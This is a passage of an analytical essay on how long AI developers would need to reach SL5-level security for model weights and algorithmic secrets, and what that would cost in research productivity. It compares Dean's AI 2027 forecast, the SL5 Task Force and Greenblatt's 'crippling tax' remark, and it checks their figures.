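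These sources are also less independent than they look. Nevo was the RAND study's lead author, Thiergart both gave the talk and led work on the SL5 draft, and all the sources use RAND's security levels. Their similar timescales are therefore weaker evidence than similar estimates from people who had worked separately.

None of these timescales is a slowdown factor. If a new site took three years to build, a developer could continue its research at the old level of security and lose almost nothing until the move, or stop research until the site was ready and lose three years.

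### Twelve months in *AI 2027*

Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario, estimates that a leading developer would take about 12 months to raise the security of its model weights from the third level to the fifth. He assumes that the government makes this a top priority, partly because China has stolen an American model, and that the work happens in 2027, when AI models in the scenario are better at hacking than the best humans.

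Dean based some of his forecasts on anonymous polls of security professionals at workshops, and he cites two of these polls as evidence that SL5 is difficult. The respondents largely agreed that developers would need government help, and there was some agreement that even top-priority help would take more than six months. More than six months could mean 12 months or five years, so the poll only weakly supports his 12-month estimate, which is mainly his own judgement.

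Dean's fifth level is also more exact than RAND's, which requires only a plausible claim of protection. Dean requires a 95 per cent chance of stopping the most capable states from stealing the weights in under two months. Another definition, from an online discussion among people who follow AI safety, requires an 80 to 90 per cent chance of resisting theft for two years. If a state had an independent 5 per cent chance of success every two months, the weights would have only a 54 per cent chance of remaining secure for two years. A system could therefore meet Dean's definition but fall well short of the stricter one, even though people might call both standards SL5.

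The 12 months also cover only securing the weights. In Dean's forecast, protecting algorithmic secrets at the same level takes until 2028. By then the American developer has cut the number of people with broad access to recent secrets from about 2,000 to about 100. Dean assumes that, at least at first, roughly one employee in 200 is a spy or under a foreign state's control. At that rate, a group of 200 people has a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one such employee, and a group of 100 has a 39 per cent chance.

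Dean gives these numbers for the protection but doesn't estimate how much research is lost when 1,900 people no longer have access. The omission makes some sense within the scenario, because AI is doing much of the research by then. A developer whose researchers still did most of the work could not expect the same measure to cause such a small loss.

Dean writes that stealing secrets takes around a million times less bandwidth than stealing weights, but the amounts he gives, one kilobyte and two terabytes, differ by a factor of two billion. Although the mistake doesn't affect his conclusion that secrets are harder to protect, anyone repeating his million-fold ratio would be wrong by a factor of 2,000.

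In the *AI 2027* scenario, the developer closes many of the fast internet connections out of its data centres after the theft, which the scenario describes as having a "relatively low penalty to progress". The model fills about ten terabytes, and copying it out would now take more than three months, implying a limit of about 1.3 megabytes a second.

A low penalty is plausible at that rate, as the earlier example of a one-megabyte limit suggested, but the claim is a judgement about one measure, which the scenario rates as a temporary version of SL4. It does not apply to the isolated networks and small compartments of SL5. It also depends on the model's size. At the same rate, a one-terabyte model could be copied out in nine days. To bring that back to three months, the developer would have to cut the limit to a tenth, and more researchers would notice the restriction.

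### A "crippling tax"

Ryan Greenblatt, by contrast, warned about productivity in January 2025, when he was discussing whether AI companies could make a thorough, checkable argument that AI better than the top human experts would almost certainly not cause a catastrophe. He thought such an argument would require at least SL5. He did not expect any company to reach SL5 if it had to do so within four years, "particularly without a crippling tax on productivity".

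Greenblatt gave no number for the tax and didn't list the measures he had in mind. He was also predicting what a company could do in only four years. With ten years, it could move into a purpose-built site and write research tools that work behind an air gap, and the tax might be much lower. Repeating the phrase without the four-year time frame turns it into a claim that SL5 is always crippling, which Greenblatt did not make in that passage.

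The SL5 Task Force's target of 2028 is within the four years that Greenblatt considered too short. Thiergart and colleagues want a standard designed for high productivity. Both sides could be right if developers reached SL5 by 2028 but lost a great deal of research in doing so.

Comparing Greenblatt's view with other estimates requires deciding how large a loss counts as crippling. If it means that each researcher completes half as much, the slowdown factor is 2. To produce that factor, controls on 40 per cent of the work would have to make that work take 3.5 times as long, while controls on all of it would have to make it take twice as long. But a developer only a month ahead of its nearest competitor might call a much smaller loss crippling. At 85 per cent of its former pace, it would fall almost two months behind its own plan within a year.
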